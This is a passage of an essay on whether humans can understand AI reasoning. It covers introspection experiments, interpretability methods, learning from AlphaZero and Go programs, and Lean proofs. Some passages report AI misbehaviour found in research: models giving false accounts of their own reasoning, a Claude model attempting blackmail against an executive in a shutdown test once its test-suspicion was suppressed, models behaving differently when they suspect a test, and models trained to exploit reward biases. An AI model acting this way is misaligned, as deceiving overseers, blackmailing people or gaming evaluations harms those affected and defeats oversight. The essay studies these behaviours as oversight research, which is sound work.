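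Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, and the publicly available Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. A report of an injected thought is therefore probably correct, but a denial is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials had an injection and a model detected a fifth of those with no false alarms, about 44% of its denials would be wrong. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

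Lindsey also made Claude appear to have answered a question with an unrelated word, "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the pattern representing "bread" into its activity from before the answer, Claude tended to say it had meant the word. Its reply therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not just on whether the word made sense. This is better evidence of introspection than the choice-blindness experiments found in people, though it also shows that someone with access to a model's activity can make it claim an intention it never had.

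### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Later experiments suggest that models are better at noticing that something has happened than at identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the effect in two openly available models, Qwen and Llama, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials. Both often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, commonly "apple". An overseer would learn from such a report that something had disturbed the model's activity, but not what it was.

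*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether Google's Gemma3-27B could detect 500 injected concepts, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 38.2% of the injections on average, but it detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 never. It was good at vivid things like garlic and thunderstorms and failed on irony, karma and pillows. Opus 4.1, by contrast, did best with abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal, so overseers can't assume that different models miss the same concepts. Even for the concepts Gemma detected most reliably, it correctly identified only about two-thirds of the injections it detected.

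Some evidence suggests that models have access to the content of their internal states. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, yet the model's answers contained some information about which concept had been injected. However, injections also shifted its answers to unrelated confusing questions, so part of the effect was a general tendency to say yes.

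These experiments test whether a model can detect and name one concept that a researcher has added, not whether it can explain how it reached an answer. Lindsey notes that models may be making up the extra details they give, such as that an injected thought feels intrusive, and that they can give wrong accounts of how they do arithmetic.

### More questions, or the same question again

The optimistic argument relies on an overseer being able to question an AI system without limit. How much this helps depends on whether the system's mistakes are independent. If a model answers a yes/no question about its own reasoning correctly 60% of the time, and each mistake is independent of the others, an overseer who asks 101 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. But repetition won't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Gemma missed the same 63 concepts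 in all 100 trials, so another hundred would probably add little. Similarly, the shoppers would have kept denying that position had an effect, however many times they were asked.

Rerunning the system on altered inputs is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the system's own account of itself. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which an overseer reads which factors the chain of thought presents as decisive, changes them and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan is the applicant's low income, the overseer can double the income and leave the rest of the application unchanged. If the model still rejects it, low income alone can't have decided the case. The overseer can also change the applicant's postcode, which the model didn't mention, and see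 whether the decision changes.

Psychologists who study people have to compare groups, as Nisbett and Bellows did with versions of a job applicant's file. This shows what influences people on average, but not what influenced one person's decision. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so an overseer may need to run it many times on each version of the input, but she can make as many copies of the model as she can afford.

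However, the overseer has to think of the right factor to change. This is easy in the hint test, because the experimenter planted the cue. In an ordinary case, the model's explanation is often her best guide to what to test, and an unfaithful explanation leads her to the wrong factors. She can rarely test everything, because two factors may matter only together, and even the lender's twenty yes/no questions allow more than a million combinations. Altered inputs can also look artificial, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently. For one kind of cue, Gema and colleagues found signs of such suspicion in up to 14.1% of one model's chains of thought.

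Rerunning a model with changed inputs can show which inputs matter, but not how the model combines them. An overseer might learn that a medical model's diagnosis depends on a patient's age and one blood test, but still not know why those two together suggest the disease.

The same reruns could also improve a model's explanations. *Position* suggests training models so that their behaviour on altered inputs matches their stated reasons. This would give AI systems something like the commitment that Peters thinks people make when they give reasons. A model that cited income in one case would have to use income in the next. Such training could make the explanation true by changing the model's decisions to fit it. That might suit a lender who wants a consistent policy, but it might also make the decisions worse if the model's original method was better than anything it could put into words.

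## What can be read from inside a neural network

To find out how a neural network combines its inputs, researchers can record every number it computes on the way to an answer. They can also change any of those numbers and continue the computation from there. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining this internal computation. But even a complete record is of little use until someone works out what the numbers represent.

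### More concepts than neurons

A neuron in a network is a unit whose activity is a single number. Reading a network would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one concept, but neurons in language models typically respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts can't each have their own.

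Two neurons can represent three concepts. The activity of the two neurons can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with each concept assigned a direction from the centre, 120 degrees from the other two. The test for a concept measures how far the point lies in that concept's direction. If only one concept is present, the measurements are 1, −½ and −½, so the positive number identifies it. If two are equally present, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, and the test still works. If all three are equally present, they cancel out and the point sits at the centre, just as it would if none were present. The arrangement therefore works only when few concepts occur together, which is normal in language because any one sentence is about very few of the things a model knows. Thousands of neurons can represent far more concepts than there are neurons, in directions that barely interfere with one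 another.

Researchers call such a direction a feature if it stands for some property of the input or of the planned output. To find features, they train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a pattern of activity *h* as a sum, *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction from a large dictionary and each *f* is the strength of that feature. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the activity accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, but label each feature afterwards by reading texts in which it is active. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict the output of part of a network from that part's input, so its features can stand in for that part's computation.

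### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Their method traces one answer at a time:

1. They build a replacement model in which features do most of the work of the neurons. It copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.
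2. Where the features don't reproduce the original activity, they add an error term to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these terms.
3. They draw an attribution graph for the answer, with features as nodes and arrows showing how strongly each one influenced the next.
4. They remove the weak nodes and arrows, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppress or swap features in the original model to check that its answer changes as the graph predicts.

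For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

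Such a graph can show an intermediate step that changing the inputs doesn't reveal. In one case, Claude reads about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and suggests asking about visual disturbances. Changing the inputs might show that the pregnancy and the blood pressure matter. The graph shows that both activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that isn't named in the prompt, and that these features activate others for its remaining symptoms. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder it had also represented. In another case, Claude suggested asking a breathless man about chest pain, and they couldn't tell from the graph whether Claude was weighing one diagnosis against another.

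### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude adds two-digit numbers differently from the way children learn to at school. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. A parallel path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

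When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that didn't teach it to describe its method. Its reply fails Nisbett and Wilson's test, because an outsider who had never seen inside the model would have guessed the same thing. A person adding on paper could truthfully say she carried the 1, since she attends to each step.

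The account from inside the network also held for cases that don't look like sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Claude had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude was in effect adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The explanation therefore has both fidelity and intelligibility, and questioning Claude, however extensively, would probably not have produced it.

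But Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For the other three-quarters, an overseer would have a complete record of the computation but no satisfactory explanation of it.

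### The part a model can put into words

Claude's false account of addition raises the question of which internal states a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in larger Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The idea of a workspace comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processes run separately and out of awareness, and that a person can report only the few contents that the brain broadcasts to all of these processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

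The Jacobian lens measures what a pattern of activity disposes the model to say. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in activity would affect the model's final layer, at that word and every later one, and averages the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix *J*, the average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(layer). Multiplying a pattern of activity by *J*, and then by the model's table for turning final activity into words, produces a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the concepts the model is generally disposed to express.

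When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list of concepts read from inside the model includes "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. So a model also reasons with the concepts it can report.

To see how much depends on word directions, Gurnee and colleagues split the activity that represents a concept into a part made up of a few such directions and a remainder. For a typical concept, the first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in activity, but it had far more influence on what Claude reported. They made a similar split for the unspoken middle step of two-step questions like the one about the spider.

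| What the researchers swapped | New concept was among Claude's five likeliest reports | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept made up of word directions | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

Even the 28% arose mostly because the remainder caused later layers to restore the word directions. When the researchers prevented this, the figure fell to 6%.

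At any moment, about 25 word directions are active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity. Variance measures how large a signal is, not how much it contributes to an answer, and the lens may miss concepts that the model could report, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how much of its knowledge a model can report. Still, most of what happens inside the model seems to lie outside this workspace.

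Some of what lies outside the workspace is simple bookkeeping, such as grammar, but the same fact can be inside for one task and outside for another. Claude can break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in its workspace. If someone asks how long the line is, the number appears there and Claude reports it. This resembles Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which a good question can bring out. But being able to report the length doesn't mean Claude can report how it measured the line. Similarly, when the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

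Removing the most active word directions from many layers reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected its accuracy on multiple-choice questions or judgements of a text's mood. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, which fits the argument that models use written text when they can't hold a calculation internally.

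Well-practised processing is the most worrying omission. Ericsson and Simon thought that practice makes people's reports less complete, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the workspace if training reinforced it enough. Superhuman skill might bypass it too, if it is more like a chess grandmaster's quick moves than slow deliberation. This is a guess, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't test a superhuman skill.

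The lens has other limits. It lists only concepts whose name is a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how they fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. Some of its lists make no sense to anyone. The evidence also comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that Anthropic's paper was still changing during their discussions, partly in response to their questions. Their comments are useful criticism but not an independent replication.

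The lens can still reveal causes of good behaviour that aren't visible in the behaviour itself. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While Claude read the emails, the lens listed "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Its written reasoning called the scenario a test in 71% of them, so an overseer could have known without the lens that Claude was suspicious. When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake", Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, which showed that its suspicion was part of the reason for its good behaviour.

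### Translating activity into sentences

A list of words is a poor explanation, and several groups have trained language models to describe internal activity in full sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. A verbalizer receives a pattern of activity and writes a description, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. A closer match earns a higher score, so the verbalizer has to include whatever the reconstructor needs. The paper reports that the descriptions also become more informative during training.

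However, the pair can score well with a false description. Two people who agree that "dog" means a cake recipe can understand each other, but they will mislead anyone who doesn't know their code. Researchers can check part of a description against the text that the model was reading. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), these descriptions make false claims about that text, and the rate doesn't fall with training.

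*How robust are natural language autoencoders* asks whether training for reconstruction pushes descriptions towards the truth. Some verbalizers started out giving plausible descriptions, and training lowered their share of plausible descriptions from 21% to 7.6%. Others started out giving implausible ones, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs, and training raised their share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The researchers say this casts doubt on the method only if it also holds at larger scale. They also avoid calling an implausible description false, because it could conceivably describe something in the computation.

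Another approach trains a model to answer questions about internal activity, using questions whose answers are already known, usually because the original text contains them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used existing labels to train models to describe features and other internal activity. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, explained itself better than any of the baseline methods. A version almost nine times larger was significantly worse at explaining the small model, but a close relative of the small model's size did about as well as the small model itself. Similarity to the model being explained thus seems to matter more than general ability. The model best able to explain a powerful system may therefore be a copy of that system, which an overseer has no better reason to trust.

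These tests only check whether a translator can identify what the model was reading, or whether its output matches reference labels that contain errors. On some measures, the trained models scored higher than the labels themselves. An overseer mainly wants to know how the model reasoned, but there is usually no known correct answer to check against. Researchers can create one by training a model to misbehave. Gurnee and colleagues' lens passed two tests of this kind. It listed "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit biases in its scoring, and "secretly" and "trick" for one inclined to write malicious code.

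### Whether the features are real

Attribution graphs depend on features, and there is growing doubt that the usual methods find the ones a network actually uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. Real networks may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check the results against.

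What researchers see also depends on their method. An autoencoder's feature for animals might not activate for dogs because a separate dog feature activates instead, which would mislead anyone who relied on the "animals" label. Gurnee and colleagues found that an older lens, which learns to match the model's final output, tends to skip the intermediate steps that their own lens shows.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised with tricks that the detector hadn't seen in training. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity fitted to labelled examples, did this almost perfectly. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One with about twenty features could, but it did clearly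 worse on the new tricks. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the autoencoder had lost information useful for the task. The team reduced its work on autoencoders and questioned whether a network has a single set of "true concepts" to find.

They did find autoencoders useful for noticing flaws in their data, such as formatting that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such tasks with simpler methods.

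These results are stronger evidence against using autoencoders as detectors than against using them to discover what a network knows. Someone training a linear probe has to decide what to look for and label examples of it, which is possible for harmful requests but not for a concept that no human has. An autoencoder can find features without labels, though people still have to recognise what it found. The information that autoencoders lose is a more serious problem for explanation, because it could be what makes the system better than its overseer.

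### Short explanations of complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the search for neurons and circuits is mistaken in principle. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. In such systems, many weak interactions produce patterns that are easier to study at a higher level. They doubt that anyone could condense terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which often carry the risks. They also point to the field's poor record. One popular method for showing which parts of a picture a network relied on gave nearly the same results after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the neurons they found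 worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The comparison of terabytes with a paragraph is the weaker argument, since a network's size doesn't determine how long a description of its behaviour has to be. The warning about unusual cases is more persuasive. An attribution graph partly avoids this problem by explaining a single answer, however unusual, but someone first has to notice that the answer needs explaining.

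Smith and colleagues share some of this pessimism but think an imperfect explanation can still be useful, for instance if it helps overseers tell whether a model is only pretending to be aligned. Potts (2025) replies to sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories is rising fast. That is weak evidence on its own, because researchers choose which cases to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points to research suggesting that interpretability can help people understand patterns that AI has found in DNA and protein sequences. Such cases matter more here than the example about the capital of Texas, because people didn't already know the answers.

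Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", but they favour another way of looking inside networks, called representation engineering. It reads and alters patterns across many neurons, for example to make a model more honest. Gurnee and colleagues' lens, which appeared a year after that criticism, is arguably closer to representation engineering than to tracing circuits.

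### The same access to a working brain

Hendrycks and Hiscott note that an MRI scanner can show which areas of the brain a task involves but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags seconds behind neural activity and blurs together huge numbers of neurons. Electrodes that doctors implant in some patients for treatment can record individual neurons, but only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion. Researchers can't use MRI on a surgeon while she operates, or replace one concept in her brain with another to see whether she makes a different cut.

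Lindsey and colleagues plotted how their model's features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They could rerun any sum with one feature changed and everything else the same. Their method explained only a quarter of short prompts, but neuroscientists can't trace a single decision of a working expert in comparable detail. Inspection clearly reveals more about how an AI reaches an answer than about how a human expert does.

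People are similar enough to one another that an overseer rarely needs to examine a surgeon's neurons. A dictionary of features is specific to one network, so researchers may have to train and label a new one for the network's successor. The lens is easier to redo for each new model because it needs only one matrix per layer.

In nearly all the worked examples, researchers could recognise what they found because they already knew the concept, such as Texas, preeclampsia or last digits. Gurnee and colleagues' lens can indicate a protein's function from its raw sequence, which few people could do, but it does so with existing words. If a network used a concept that no human has, its feature might look like an unrelated collection of texts, and the lens might give one of the lists that make no sense. Researchers would then have to teach people the concept before anyone could label the feature,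 as some have tried to do with concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

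## Teaching humans what chess and Go programs discovered

To teach people a concept that only a machine has, researchers first have to separate it from the concepts that people and the machine share. Chess suits this work because players have written down their knowledge for centuries and computers can measure how good a move is. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by learning only from games against itself.

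### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the program's network with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the network's activations. The concepts included scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, computes for things like king safety, as well as 116 concepts the researchers programmed themselves. They fitted most probes to about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

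The probes recovered many of these concepts accurately, though not perfectly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from only the difference in the two sides' pieces, and the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. AlphaZero matched quite a few human concepts, even though the pessimistic argument is right that nothing in its training forced it to.

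The probes accounted for much less of the second half of the network. For most concepts, their accuracy rose through roughly the first ten of 20 layers, then levelled off or fell. The later layers must have been choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the list. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network, then harder again. When McGrath and colleagues split the later layers' activity into components without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of them.

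In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from its deeper layers. Both results fit the hypothesis that the deeper layers use concepts that people lack. But a linear probe can miss a familiar concept if the network stores it in a more complicated form.

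What AlphaZero learned also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply and two strongly preferred another. Many human experts consider the two replies equally good. So a person who learns from a single run may pick up some of its arbitrary preferences along with its discoveries.

### Finding concepts that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find the missing concepts and teach them to people. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activity, much like the features that researchers look for in language models, but they look for concepts that explain a plan of several moves.

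AlphaZero picks a move by searching through possible continuations and using its network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Schut and colleagues used that search as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, preferred different moves. Whatever settles such a position is probably something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. They recorded the network's activity along the line of play that the search chose and along lines that it rejected.
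3. They looked for a vector *v* for which *v* · *z*⁺ is larger than *v* · *z*⁻ at each step, where *z*⁺ is the activity on the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity on a rejected one. Among the vectors that passed, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

Suppose the activity consists of three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) on a rejected one. A vector that counts only the second number scores the chosen line higher, at 5 against 1. A vector that counts only the third number, with its sign reversed, also scores it higher, at −1 against −3. Adding a rejected line with activity (2, 3, 0) rules out the vector based on the third number, which scores the new line 0, but not the one based on the second, which scores it 3. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each chosen line with several rejected ones. For plans that work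 by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero could teach each concept to a weaker network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on the rest. Students learned much faster from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

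The researchers then filtered for novelty. They ran human games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set could reconstruct it more accurately than the human set, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

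The novelty filter shows that an idea is less typical of human games than of AlphaZero's, but a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up. Schut and colleagues also count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. The concepts they found often combined known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. These may be easier to teach than a concept that doesn't build on anything humans already know.

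### Four grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

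| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's change as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant by the usual standard, but by a much narrower margin.

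A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set may have been easier. The players may also have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers ran a comparison like this on the student networks but not on the people. They fairly describe the human results as a proof of concept.

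### Learning without a definition

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters by example, as chess coaches often do with puzzles on a common theme. The grandmasters never saw a name or description of a concept. The researchers avoided explanations because these might have been faulty, and their method doesn't produce any in words.

Verbal explanations worked fairly well for single moves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, prompting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could profitably give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. If the pawn had stayed put, the same sacrifice would have lost. A club player can follow this explanation even if she would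 never have found the move.

Describing the concept behind several such moves was much harder. The researchers suggest that the concept this puzzle illustrates involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces, but that could describe a great deal of good chess. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also mapped how the concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but those links don't define it. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

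If the gains are real, people acquired skill from AlphaZero without anyone putting it into words. The physicists who copied a working laser had learned in much the same way, by imitating a layout whose purpose they couldn't state. People may therefore be able to learn a machine's concept that no one can articulate, so the lack of a ready-made word for it isn't enough to support the pessimistic argument. A grandmaster who has absorbed the concept can use it at the board, but an overseer would still need it in words to know when it will fail or to explain it to a colleague. The method also relied on students who were already among the best in the world, and Schut and colleagues expect that other people might need a different kind of teaching.

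The study also doesn't settle whether its concepts reflect how AlphaZero chose its moves. A vector can separate chosen lines from rejected ones without being the reason AlphaZero chose them, and several concepts may contribute to one plan.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data on what people learn from a superhuman program, though under less controlled conditions. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. Each move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move with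 a 52% chance of winning scored 97 if KataGo's move had a 55% chance.

The quality of professional play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players began to make novel moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues defined the novel move in each game as the first to produce a sequence that no earlier game in their database contained. These moves also got better. Before the programs arrived, they scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points.

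Players might simply have memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.
- Players' replies improved even when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.
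- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records hardly changed the rise in novelty.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They are weaker evidence against memorising smaller patterns, because a sequence in one corner can recur on a board that is otherwise new. A player may also have memorised a good move from a program whose preferences differ from KataGo's. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They found that players' moves came to match the program's suggestions more closely, and that the gains were largest early in the game, where uncertainty is highest. But the opening is the easiest part of the game to memorise. Players probably both memorised moves and came to understand the game better, but neither study shows in what proportion.

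### Moves, evaluations and variations

AlphaGo's victory gave professionals remarkable moves to study, but they couldn't query the program. *Measuring an adaptive change in human decision-making from AI* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves and found that players learned after they could observe an AI's reasoning. Karlsson, in an essay on this research, dates the change to about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, came out.

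The "reasoning" that a program of this kind can display is its estimate of each move's chance of winning and the continuations it predicts, not reasons in words. A player who doesn't understand why her move is bad can play it on the screen, see the reply that refutes it, and then change one stone to check whether the refutation still works. She has to work out the principle herself, so this helps only someone strong enough to interpret the results.

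The timing suggests that access to evaluations and variations helped more than AlphaGo's moves alone, but it can't prove this. Leela Zero also gave players an unlimited supply of new moves, in any position they liked, so they may have gained from the extra examples rather than the displays. By then, players had also spent longer absorbing AlphaGo's games. In December 2017, DeepMind released AlphaGo Teach, which showed estimated win rates for moves in 6,000 popular openings (SiliconANGLE, *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo*, 2017). Because the two tools appeared so close together, it is hard to tell from the records which kind of information mattered. An experiment could settle this by giving some players only the program's moves, others the win rates as well, and a third group the freedom to explore variations.

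Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess. Their grandmasters saw a fixed set of AlphaZero's lines. An interactive version would let them try their own plans and see how AlphaZero responds. The Go records give some reason to expect this would help, although Karlsson observes that human players have so far improved without keeping up with the programs.

### New words and machine teachers

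Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that people need new words for the machines' concepts. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise. Chess players already have words like this, such as "zugzwang", which refers to a position in which a player would be fine if she could pass, but every legal move makes things worse. Someone who knows the word doesn't need that description repeated in every explanation.

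Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the idea with two invented words for language models. One let users control the length of a model's answers, and the other produced more varied answers. These results show that a new word can help people control a model, but not that it can teach them something only the model knew, since people already understand length and variety. If AlphaZero's concept had a name, somebody would still have to teach its meaning, perhaps through the same puzzles, before the name could make later explanations shorter.

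A language model might do that teaching in conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should work out what its user understands and adapt its explanations to help the user understand the model better. They hope people could learn superhuman concepts this way instead of falling further behind. They argue for pursuing this research but don't report an experiment with students. They warn that the method gives up some completeness and is less suitable for high-stakes cases where a model may be deceptive. The method is also hard to evaluate, because each student's replies change what the model teaches next.

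An AI might honestly teach a method that it doesn't use itself. Claude says it adds by carrying the 1, but it actually adds in a different way. A child who learned from Claude's explanation would get her sums right without learning how Claude adds, so better marks alone can't show that a student has learned the AI's method. An examiner would need problems on which the two methods give different answers, such as chess positions in which AlphaZero's move goes against the principles that human players learn.

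## The AI-made mathematical proofs of 2026

An AlphaZero concept can help a grandmaster even if nobody can put it into words, but a mathematical proof has to give a reason for every step. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and wrote some of the proofs in Lean in enough detail for a computer to check them. The Lean proofs state every reason, so if people still learn little from them, there must be another cause.

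### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from a few axioms by fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that it is an older, strictly literal kind of program, unlike the language models whose work it checks. A model can make thousands of mistakes while it looks for a proof, because Lean will reject any file that still contains a mistake.

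A file that passes can still mislead people:

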